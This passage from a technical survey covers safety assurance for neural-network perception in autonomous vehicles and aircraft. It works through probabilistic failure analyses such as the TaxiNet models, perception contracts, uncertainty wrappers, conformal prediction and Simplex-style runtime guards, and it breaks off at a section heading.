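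Now suppose that one approach in 1,000 meets a condition, such as low sun behind the stopped car, that raises the miss rate to 90%. The chance becomes

0.999 × 0.05¹⁰ + 0.001 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.00035

which is about 3.5 in 10,000. That is more than three billion times the first figure, and practically all of it comes from the one approach in 1,000. Yet the average miss rate has risen only from 5% to 5.085%, a change that an ordinary test of single images would probably not reveal. If a car approaches a stopped vehicle once every 100 kilometres, it now meets a ten-frame gap about once in 290,000 kilometres.

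The example also shows that the miss rate in the bad condition matters far more than the ordinary miss rate. Halving the ordinary miss rate to 2.5% makes no visible difference to the risk, while lowering the miss rate in the bad condition from 90% to 50% cuts the risk by a factor of about 360, to roughly one in a million.

Salay and colleagues build this dependence on conditions into their safety case. They treat the acceptable crash probability as a budget and divide it among driving scenarios. The share that a scenario uses is the product of three numbers: how often the scenario occurs, how often the network produces the hazardous pattern in it, and how often the pattern then ends in a crash. They split the middle number further, by conditions that affect perception:

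P(pattern in scenario) = Σ P(pattern in scenario under condition j) × P(condition j in scenario)

The conditions must not overlap, and one of them is the normal case, where nothing unusual is present. Weather records can supply the frequency of rain, and sales figures that of unusual vehicle colours.

Even within one condition, errors in successive frames may be linked. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car waiting to turn left that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. They treat the errors as independent if rain causes them, since rain disturbs each frame separately. If the other vehicle's reflective surface causes them, the same error will recur across frames. The low-sun calculation above assumed independence at the 90% miss rate. If that rate instead means that the detector misses nine cars in ten throughout their approach and sees the tenth in every frame, the chance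 of a ten-frame gap rises from 3.5 to 9 in 10,000. Without any assumption about how misses are linked, a 5% miss rate guarantees only that the detector fails in all of ten given frames at most 5% of the time.

Calculating the miss rate for a sequence from the rate for single frames also magnifies sampling error. If a detector misses the car in 500 of 10,000 test frames, or 5%, the formula that Salay and colleagues use for a 99% confidence bound gives a miss rate of up to 5.6%. Raising each rate to the tenth power gives the probability of ten misses in a row, which is almost three times as high for the 5.6% bound as for 5%.

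### Whether engineers need to know the cause

Under SOTIF, engineers should identify the conditions that trigger hazardous errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary for a neural network. A network may miss an object because of the background, or because of a noise pattern that nobody could describe. To prove the cause, engineers would need a second image that differed only in the suspected condition, and they often can't produce one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead propose dividing the operating conditions into groups and measuring the rate of the hazardous error pattern in each group.

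The missed-frames example partly supports them. If engineers count ten-frame gaps directly in recorded approaches, they don't need to know the cause or assume independence. They would expect to find three or four gaps in 10,000 approaches. But among 1,000 approaches, there is a 37% chance that none meets the bad condition, in which case the tests would show no problem. An engineer who suspects low sun can record 1,000 approaches in low sun, whereas collecting that many by driving at random would take about a million approaches. Engineers therefore don't strictly need to know the likely triggers, but without that knowledge, gathering the evidence can take too much driving.

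### Working forwards from measured errors

The forward calculation starts from the network's confusion matrix rather than from a particular crash. Engineers turn the matrix into a table of error probabilities, which replaces the camera and the network in a model of the whole system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along airport taxiways.

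TaxiNet uses an image of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and its heading relative to that line, in degrees. The analysis sorts position into five ranges and heading into three: left, straight and right. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

For each true state s and each estimate s′, the table holds

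α(s, s′) = C(s, s′) / Σ C(s, ·)

where C(s, s′) is the number of test images taken in state s for which the network reported s′, and the sum covers all the reports it gave for images in state s. The data set had 11,108 images. In 7,035 of them the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, and TaxiNet classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. The corresponding probabilities are 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

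With these tables, the system can be modelled as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. For example, when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the position table gives an 84.2% probability that TaxiNet reports it as central, 1.0% as left and 14.8% as right. Combining the position and heading tables with the controller's rules gives a 61% probability that the aircraft continues straight, 27% that it steers right and 12% that it steers left.

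If the aircraft steers right, it ends up to the right of the line and pointing right, and should turn back. In this state, the network's errors have a 3.7% chance of making the controller steer right again, which takes the aircraft past the heading limit. So an aircraft that starts in the ideal position has about a 1% chance of failing within two steps. No single misreading is enough to cause this failure, and its probability depends as much on the controller's rules as on the network's accuracy.

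Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, to do this arithmetic for every possible path. This took less than a tenth of a second for a chain of 30 steps. The table's size depends on the number of possible outputs, not the size of the network, so the method works equally well for a network with a billion weights.

### The effect of a runtime check

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to extract rules that link certain internal neuron values with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system goes to a safe state.

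Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. The network classified position correctly on 65.8% of those images, compared with 62.4% of the full set, and heading on 76%, compared with 70%. These gains are modest, but errors have to combine to cause a failure, so the system can benefit more than the network does. With the tables for images that pass the check, the chance of failure in the two-step example above falls from 1% to about 0.4%.

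Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the system would very rarely have to give up, and took this as evidence that the safe state works well. That conclusion is weaker than the others, because the model treats each new image as an independent draw. On that assumption, ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive photographs of the same dark taxiway will probably look much alike, so the system might give up often in the conditions where the network is least reliable.

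### How certain the probabilities are

The entries in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. For an aircraft pointing straight ahead, the 95% confidence interval around 67.5% runs from about 66.4% to 68.6%. Far fewer images show the aircraft at the edges of the taxiway. Only 398 show it far to the left, and the interval for the probability of classifying that position correctly runs from about 21% to 30%. The analysis is therefore least certain at the edges, where errors matter most because the aircraft can leave the taxiway in a single step.

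Păsăreanu and colleagues carried this uncertainty through to the final result with a tool called FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the probability that the whole system fails. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and the runtime check made the intervals narrower. However, they could not compute them for more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

They also had to leave out errors that never appeared in the data. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. In a three-step comparison, adding the unobserved errors changed the interval very little. Over a long run, or for a system with a much lower failure rate, they could account for most of the risk.

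### Bright and dark taxiways

The 2023 tables combined images taken in different light. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues separated bright images from dark ones and built a table for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network reported it as pointing left 621 times and gave the correct answer 499 times.

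They then computed the chance of failure over two successive scenarios of 20 steps each. They assumed a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft started on the line and pointing straight, and reported the worst case over all starting conditions that satisfy this assumption.

| Lighting in the two scenarios | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
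| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 |

The pooled result applies to an airport where the light changes at random with every image. It is ten times too high for an aircraft in constant bright light and little more than half the true figure for one in constant darkness. The order of bright and dark stretches also matters, because an aircraft leaving a dark stretch is more likely to be out of position when the bright one starts.

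As in the missed-frames example, an average over conditions hides that bad conditions last. It also changes the practical conclusion, since the system appears unusable from the pooled figure but far safer in daylight from the separate ones. Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute numbers with caution because their models of the aircraft and controller are simple. The contrast between bright and dark conditions is more reliable than either figure alone.

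### Many scenarios in succession

Engineers often can't predict how many scenarios a system will go through, or in what order. Watson and colleagues therefore proved a rule for any number of them. If the probability of failure in each scenario is at most e, the probability of failure over k successive scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

The proof doesn't assume that scenarios are independent, although this formula looks like the one for independent events. It requires a condition on the system's state at the start of each scenario. If the system meets the condition, its chance of failure in that scenario must be at most e, and if it doesn't fail, it must still meet the condition at the end. Otherwise, the aircraft could drift a little further from the line in each scenario, and its chance of failure in later ones could exceed e.

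For bright scenarios, they found a condition that works with e = 0.01. The bound is then 9.6% for 10 scenarios and 63% for 100. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios they used e = 0.306, which gives 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. The true probability can be lower, because the rule assumes the worst permitted start every time. But unless e is zero, the bound approaches 100% as k grows, so a small failure rate in one short test is little evidence of safety over a long period of operation.

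Watson and colleagues obtained a bound of zero in one case. In a model of a small racing car that steers by lidar, they found a condition under which the car never failed on straight sections, however many it drove through. Under similar starting conditions, the worst-case probability of failure was 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns. They suggest that such a car might be acceptable on a clockwise track but would need more work for an anticlockwise one. In this case, restricting where the car operates reduces the risk without changing the network.

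### Perception contracts

A third approach, the perception contract, avoids probabilities. It assigns each true state a set of outputs that the perception system may give. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the set has to include everything the real perception system outputs over a stated range of environments. Engineers must also prove that the vehicle stays within a safe set of states as long as every output is one the contract allows.

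The RSS rule for following distance, for example, required a gap of 56.5 metres with both cars at 20 metres per second. Suppose a contract guarantees that perception never overstates the leader's speed by more than 1 metre per second. The follower can then assume the leader is travelling at 19, and the required gap becomes 58.9 metres. The extra 2.4 metres covers every error the contract allows, however often it occurs.

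This makes verification much easier because engineers need only a bound on the error, not a model of the camera, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* points out. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its algorithm refines the contract using test data and the safety requirement. It identifies the states and environments in which the aircraft can land safely, and can also find conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a low sun. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) presents a related method that uses the network's output to bound its error, so that the controller can allow for the error while the system is running.

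Watson and colleagues note that contracts can't quantify safety when the network breaks them. If a detector stays within its bound 99.9% of the time, the proof doesn't cover the other 0.1%, whereas a table of probabilities would at least include the large errors that appeared in the tests. Engineers also build these contracts from data, so the claim that the network always stays within the bound is a generalisation from examples.

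### What the calculations assume

All these methods need data that represent the conditions of use. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples from the distribution the system will meet in operation, and that this distribution does not change. The TaxiNet analysis would have produced a much lower probability of failure for the same network and aircraft if its data set had contained fewer dark images.

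Separate tables for bright and dark light reduce the problem only if engineers have chosen the right conditions. Within each condition, the Markov chain assumes that errors depend only on the aircraft's current state. A patch of repainted taxiway that causes errors in every image would break this assumption, as the reflective car does. The error would persist, but the model would treat it as a series of separate chance errors. Engineers could add a table for repainted taxiways, but they would first have to notice that the paint affects the network.

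Engineers also need to know how often conditions occur together. Salay and colleagues point out that poor visibility from rain is more likely when the road is slippery. Suppose that it rains during 10% of all driving but during 80% of driving on slippery roads, and that a detector produces a hazardous pattern in one of every 1,000 approaches in rain and one of every 100,000 otherwise. If engineers use the 10% figure for slippery roads, where cars take longest to stop, they get a rate of about 1.1 in 10,000. The correct rate is about 8 in 10,000, or about seven times as high.

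The list of scenarios may also be incomplete, so Salay and colleagues reserve part of the risk budget for unlisted ones. As one possible basis for the size of that reserve, they mention a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6% uncovered. But the catalogue records crashes by human drivers. An automated car can fail in situations that people handle easily, so unlisted scenarios could account for a considerably larger share of its crashes.

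*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an analysis still applies in a new environment. Its model gives each perception error an interval of probabilities rather than a single value. The verification program assumes the worst values within these intervals, which gives a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe. The method then uses data from the new environment to compute how likely it is that the true error probabilities there lie within the intervals. The final guarantee has two levels, for example 95% confidence that the system is safe at least 99% of the time. Wider intervals make it more likely that the new environment fits the model, but they lower the level of safety that engineers can prove.

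In tests on a synthetic task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. Peper and colleagues recommend summarising the result by the median confidence over all states, because states with little data make the minimum very low. However, their formal guarantee for new environments applies to the minimum, and a high median can hide a few states where the model no longer holds, which may be the states closest to a crash. The method also needs data from the new environment before the system operates there, so it can't detect a change during a journey.

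## Estimating perception uncertainty while the system runs

Tests before release measure a network's error rate over many images. During a journey, the car also needs an estimate of how reliable the network's output is for the current image. If that estimate is sound, the conventional rules around the network can make the car drive more cautiously when an error is more likely.

In the following-distance example, both cars travelled at 20 metres per second and the follower kept a gap of 56.5 metres. If the runtime estimate puts the leader's speed between 17 and 20 metres per second, the follower has to assume 17. It must then either widen the gap to 63.4 metres or keep the gap and slow to 18.9 metres per second. If the range becomes too wide for either response, the car can hand over to a driver or stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that an aircraft whose runtime check keeps rejecting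 images could similarly slow down or alert an operator.

*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) points out that the value of an estimate depends on the rule that uses it. It also depends on the manoeuvre. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise to the camera images of a learned driving planner and allowed its average path error to rise by up to 15%. Over all scenarios, the planner stayed within that limit up to a noise level of 50. It tolerated 70, the highest level tested, at intersections and stop signals, but only 30 when edging to the right. The last figure comes from seven clips, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact limits are uncertain. Still, a single uncertainty limit for every manoeuvre will probably be too strict for some and too loose for others.

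### Where uncertainty comes from

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two types, and *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines both. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and more training doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

For safety work, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) attributes uncertainty to three sources: input quality, model fit and scope compliance. For a network that reads German traffic signs, rain on the lens lowers input quality, a sign that rarely appeared in training exposes a weakness in model fit, and driving into France takes the network outside its intended scope.

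The three sources call for different responses. The car can wait until it is closer to a blurred sign, and engineers can collect more examples of a rare one. When the network is used outside its intended scope, the measured error rates no longer apply, so the safest response is to stop relying on the network.

Software can check some limits of the scope directly, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with a map. For others, it has to measure how closely the current input resembles the development data, which is harder. Learned detectors of unusual conditions can also fail. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not reliably separate fog from other conditions.

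Some designs combine several sources of uncertainty in one estimate. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses hazard analysis to identify the operating conditions that matter for an automated parking system. It links these conditions and the perception network's own uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, and updates this model with observations as the car moves.

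### Calibrated confidence scores

Most detectors give each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are real objects. Raw scores often aren't calibrated, in which case engineers use labelled images to fit a correction.

Taylor and colleagues show how a rule can use a calibrated score. Let p be the probability that a detection is real, and let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. Keeping the detection costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs the equivalent of λp. The rule should therefore keep the detection when

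1 − p ≤ λp, or p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the rule keeps every detection with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%.

They fitted the probabilities on 21,831 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving images. On other BDD100K images, the average calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog images from another collection, DAWN, about 17% of the detections given a probability near 9.1% were real. The rule would therefore discard some detections it should keep in fog, when drivers most need help. Recalibrating on fog images could correct this if the car can detect fog.

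Calibration also can't help with objects the detector misses entirely. In these datasets, it missed 11% to 18% of objects, even at its lowest score setting.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is informative. If a network is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence for every image, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the car can't use them to decide when to slow down.

### Uncertainty wrappers

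Kläs and Sembach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates a network's error rate without access to its internals. It bases the estimate on conditions that other parts of the system can detect, such as rain or darkness.

Engineers build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts inputs into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain daylight images with no rain and little motion blur. The engineers count the network's errors in each group on separate calibration data and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a chosen confidence level. During operation, the software answers the questions for each input and looks up the bound for the matching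 group. Safety engineers can read the tree and check whether its questions make sense.

Small groups of images get high upper bounds on the error rate even if the network makes no errors on them. With 200 independent images and no errors, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 3.4%. An error-free group needs at least 956 images to get a bound of 0.72%.

Groß and colleagues tested wrappers on series of photographs taken as a car approached German traffic signs. They added rain, darkness, dirt, blur and other defects to match realistic weather and locations. The network misclassified 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over successive images of the same sign lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

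They then compared ways of estimating the uncertainty of the combined result. Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images gave highly overconfident estimates because the errors were not independent, as in the missed-frames example. Using the highest of the individual estimates avoided most of the overconfidence but was far too cautious.

The improved wrapper also takes into account how many of the earlier results agree with the combined one, and how certain those results were. It gave its lowest uncertainty bound, 0.72%, to 65.9% of cases. A wrapper that processed each image separately gave its lowest bound, which was more than twice as high, to only about half as many cases. With the improved wrapper, the car could drive normally in most cases and cautiously only in the rest.

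The experiment has two important limits. All the images were within the intended scope, so the experiment did not test whether a wrapper can recognise inputs outside that scope. Each series also contributed ten related images, so a group of 200 could contain as few as 20 series. A bound that treats the images as independent will then be too low.

A wrapper can also hide a rare trigger. If its decision tree doesn't split on the position of the sun, it groups images with low sun with those taken in dry daylight and gives them the same low uncertainty bound.

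### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α, where engineers choose α. It works with any network because it uses only the errors the network made on a set of calibration examples. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* gives the standard formula. Engineers sort the N calibration errors from smallest to largest and take as the threshold the error in position

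k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and its errors on nine calibration images are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 metres. For 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest error is 1.6 metres. If the network estimates a distance of 40 metres, the range is 38.4 to 41.6 metres, and a cautious braking rule uses 38.4.

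This method assumes that the nine known errors and the unknown error on the new image are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the ten could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from first (smallest) to tenth (largest). It exceeds the eighth-smallest calibration error only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%.

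The argument holds even if the network is inaccurate, since a poor network produces a wider range. But it does require enough images for the chosen coverage. With nine images and 95% coverage, k is 10, but there are only nine errors. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 images, and 99.9% requires at least 999.

For a classifier, the method returns a set of classes. If the probability threshold is 0.3 and the network assigns 0.55 to "left", 0.40 to "straight" and 0.05 to "right", the set contains "left" and "straight". The system then needs an action that is safe in both cases.

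Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared uncertainty wrappers with conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*. Wrappers gave more reliable estimates of the chance that a single answer was wrong, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to different inputs. Engineers can therefore use a wrapper if the driving rule needs an error probability, or conformal prediction if the rule has to cover a list of possibilities.

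The conformal guarantee is an average over inputs. Suppose 95% of images show ordinary light and 5% show low sun, and the range contains the true value in 94% of the ordinary images but only 14% of the low-sun ones. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 90%, so the 90% guarantee holds even though the range is wrong in 86% of low-sun images.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the nine images an engineer happens to collect may give a threshold that is too low.

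### Coverage and caution in two experiments

Taylor and colleagues used a related method, conformal risk control, to limit the share of objects that a camera detector misses. It chooses the highest confidence threshold for which

nR / (n + 1) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images. The second term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. With 100 images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects during calibration.

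The limit on missed objects was 20%. With one threshold for all the weather in the DAWN collection, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but the detector raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Limiting missed objects led to many more false alarms at night. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought this back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector then meets its limit on misses but is unusable, because no car could brake for that many false objects. Taylor and colleagues developed their rule based on λ because the conformal threshold gives engineers no control over the number of false alarms.

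Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured the drawbacks of conformal prediction in a system that acts on what it perceives. A simulated robot stood in for an aircraft following a taxiway. Its network classified camera images into 15 combinations of position and heading, and conformal prediction turned each classification into a set of possible combinations. The robot could steer left, steer right or go straight, but it could take an action only if that action was acceptably safe for every combination in the set.

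Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made the robot fail less often. But it also enlarged the sets, so the robot more often had no action that was safe for all the possibilities. At 95% coverage, the robot completed more runs than a version that used only the network's single best answer. At the higher levels it completed fewer, because it so often had no permitted action. Whether higher coverage is an improvement depends on what the system can do when no action is permitted. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and call an operator, but a car in a fast lane may have no equally safe response.

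### When conditions change

All three mechanisms learn their numbers from past data, and those numbers can become wrong when conditions change. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined this for lidar detectors. They trained four networks from different random starting points and measured how much the networks' estimates of each detected car's position and size varied, as well as the networks' confidence that a car was there. The system rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which was chosen to limit the average share of wrong detections among those accepted.

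A threshold was chosen in clear weather to limit wrong detections to 10% of those accepted. The average share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. Before any rejection, 33% of detections were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. The confidence measure separated correct detections from wrong ones about equally well in both conditions, scoring 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Engineers who looked only at this score would have missed the problem. The rain scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole change.

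Some thresholds still met a stricter limit of 1% after conditions changed, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A system using these thresholds would rarely brake for a car that wasn't there, but it would ignore most of the cars it had correctly found. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second limit, on missed objects.

One repair is to choose a threshold for each condition, as Taylor and colleagues did. This assumes that the system can recognise the condition while it runs, and Patel and Jung note that the safety calculation has to include the errors of any rain sensor the system uses. A single threshold that passes the test in every condition needs no rain sensor, but it makes the system more cautious than necessary in easy conditions.

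Engineers can also reweight the calibration data. If fog makes up 1% of the calibration images but 20% of actual driving, each fog image counts 20 times as much as before. This works only if engineers know the new proportions and if the network's errors within fog have not changed. Reweighting can't make up for fog images that nobody collected. For an arbitrary change, theorists can bound the loss of coverage by a measure of how far the new conditions are from the old, but in practice that distance is unknown.

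A safety rule can also change the conditions the system operates in. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images collected at random positions on the taxiway. Once the safety rule restricts the robot's actions, the robot visits different positions, and its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. They suggest collecting new images from the restricted system, recalibrating and repeating the process, but they have not shown that this restores the guarantee.

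### When frames are related

A recording of 1,000 frames from one street contains much less information than 1,000 frames from different streets. Patel and Jung got a clear result in 168 of their 240 tests of transferred thresholds when they counted each frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted each recorded sequence as one example. To show that a limit of 1% holds, they needed at least 299 independent examples to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes dataset has only 150 validation sequences, of which 24 show rain in daylight, so their results for rain suggest a possible failure but don't demonstrate one.

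The usual fix is to treat a whole run as one example. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification* does this for a simulated car that has to climb a hill using blurred camera images. Dividing the permitted 5% failure probability among the 90 time steps of a run would be simpler, but each step would then need 99.94% coverage, which requires at least 1,799 calibration runs and produces very wide ranges.

The paper instead divides the hill into regions. For each run, it takes only the network's largest error in each region, so it doesn't matter how errors in successive frames are related. It then computes a conformal bound for each region and splits the 5% among the regions. The table compares versions of this method with the best result from an earlier method that varies the bound over time. Coverage is the share of 2,000 test runs in which every error stayed within its bound. Width is the size of the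 predicted range of the car's states, summed over the run, and a smaller width means less unnecessary caution.

| Method | Coverage (target 95%) | Total width | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 95.1% | 9.85 | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 95.4% | 5.27 | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 95.2% | 4.36 | 256 hours |
| Bounds that vary over time | 94.2% | 5.51 | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the predicted range was 21% narrower than with the earlier method, because large errors in one part of the hill no longer widened the bounds everywhere. The extra computing happens before the car drives, so it doesn't delay the car's reactions. The guarantee still assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs as a whole, with the same controller and similar starting positions and image quality.

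### When a good average hides a rare trigger

The low-sun example has 90% coverage overall but fails almost every time in one condition. Separate estimates for each situation can expose such failures. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a failure estimate for each driving situation and updates it during operation, accounting for uncertainty about which situation the car is in. In a test with an object detector and BDD100K images, these estimates revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate hid.

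Each situation then needs its own data. A conformal bound with 99.9% coverage in low sun requires at least 999 independent low-sun examples. Examples of dangerous outcomes are even harder to collect. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts the chance that a camera-steered vehicle will stay safe, and puts conformal bounds on those predictions. It relies on simulated vehicles because real driving data rarely contain enough safety violations.

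Seferis, Burton and Cheng doubt that conformal prediction can provide guarantees strong enough for safety-critical use. When they applied it to leading image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it did not deliver the guarantees they required. Their objection is strongest when a car relies on the conformal set alone. A 99% guarantee still allows one error in 100 images, and those errors can cluster in a single condition such as low sun. Using the method to decide when to slow down or widen a gap is easier to defend, provided a separate safeguard covers the cases it misses.

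## Checkers that override a learned component

Conditions that make a network fail, such as low sun, can also make its uncertainty estimate fail, so engineers often add a guard that can overrule the network, an arrangement called runtime assurance. If a proposed action could lead to danger, the guard substitutes a fallback, such as braking to a stop, early enough for it to work.

A checker helps because checking is easier than driving. A planner has to account for progress, comfort and the likely behaviour of everyone nearby, while a checker only has to establish that the car could still stop. This makes the checker small enough for engineers to verify, and if it works, the system stays safe however bad the planner's proposals are.

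### When to switch

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended about 20 years after its introduction. It has an advanced controller, which may be learned and need not be verified, and a simpler, verified baseline controller. A decision module switches between them. Simplex uses components that work differently since, as Bansal and colleagues note, identical copies of a program share its design flaws.

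The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system in admissible states from then on. The state of a car 5 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second is admissible, because the car hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable.

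Switching at the edge of the recoverable region would also be too late. The decision module checks only at intervals, and the system may leave the region between two checks. A common solution is to shrink the region by a margin:

margin = fastest possible change of state × time between checks

The decision module switches as soon as the system leaves the smaller region. For some systems, the test is very short. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the recoverable states as those for which xᵀPx < 1, where x lists quantities such as position and speed, and P is a matrix that engineers calculate for the baseline controller.

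Such tests run quickly, but they can be too strict. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of mathematical certificates computed in advance, and that a restrictive certificate makes the guard switch more often than necessary. Other designs calculate what is recoverable while the system runs. Some of these verify whole sequences of proposed commands and fall back on a stored safe sequence if the calculation takes too long. One approach in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) doesn't need a verified baseline controller. The guard simulates the backup manoeuvre before accepting each new action, and keeps the last manoeuvre it found safe.

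The decision module also needs a rule for when to return control to the advanced controller. If it switches back too early, the system can oscillate between the two controllers and become unstable, even though each is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a dwell time, a minimum period that the baseline controller must run before the advanced one may resume.

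These guarantees hold only if the decision module and the baseline controller run correctly. If they share a computer with the advanced controller, a fault in the advanced controller's software could stop that computer and prevent the baseline controller from taking over. Engineers therefore need to isolate both from the advanced controller.

### An aircraft inside a fence

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the whole argument holds. Learned components fly an unmanned aircraft, which counts as safe as long as it stays inside a stated block of airspace, or geofence. The guard can get the aircraft's position from a conventional navigation system and use a conventional guidance system to turn the aircraft back, so the guard doesn't need image recognition.

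Suppose the aircraft flies at 30 metres per second straight towards the fence, and the fallback is a turn with a 30-degree bank. The radius of the turn is

r = v² / (g tan 30°) ≈ 159 metres

where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft therefore gets 159 metres closer to the fence before it is flying parallel to it. If the guard checks the position twice a second and the aircraft needs a second to roll into the turn, it can cover another 45 metres first. With 10 metres added for navigation error, the guard has to intervene 214 metres from the fence. A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises the distance to about 321 metres, because the wind keeps carrying the aircraft towards the fence during the turn.

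Engineers can justify every number in this calculation by conventional means. The calculation doesn't include the learned components, so retraining them doesn't affect it as long as the aircraft's speed stays within the assumed limit. It bounds where the aircraft can go in the worst case, but it doesn't protect against a collision with another aircraft inside the fence.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that F3269-17, an ASTM International guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses guarding learned components with conventionally engineered ones that check them at run time. Crewed aircraft use the same pattern. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, has a predefined backup manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

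Designers can sometimes change a task to make this kind of guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track instead of a shared road. The bus would then not need sophisticated learned perception, though the operator would have to build the track.

### When the guard shares the network's picture of the road

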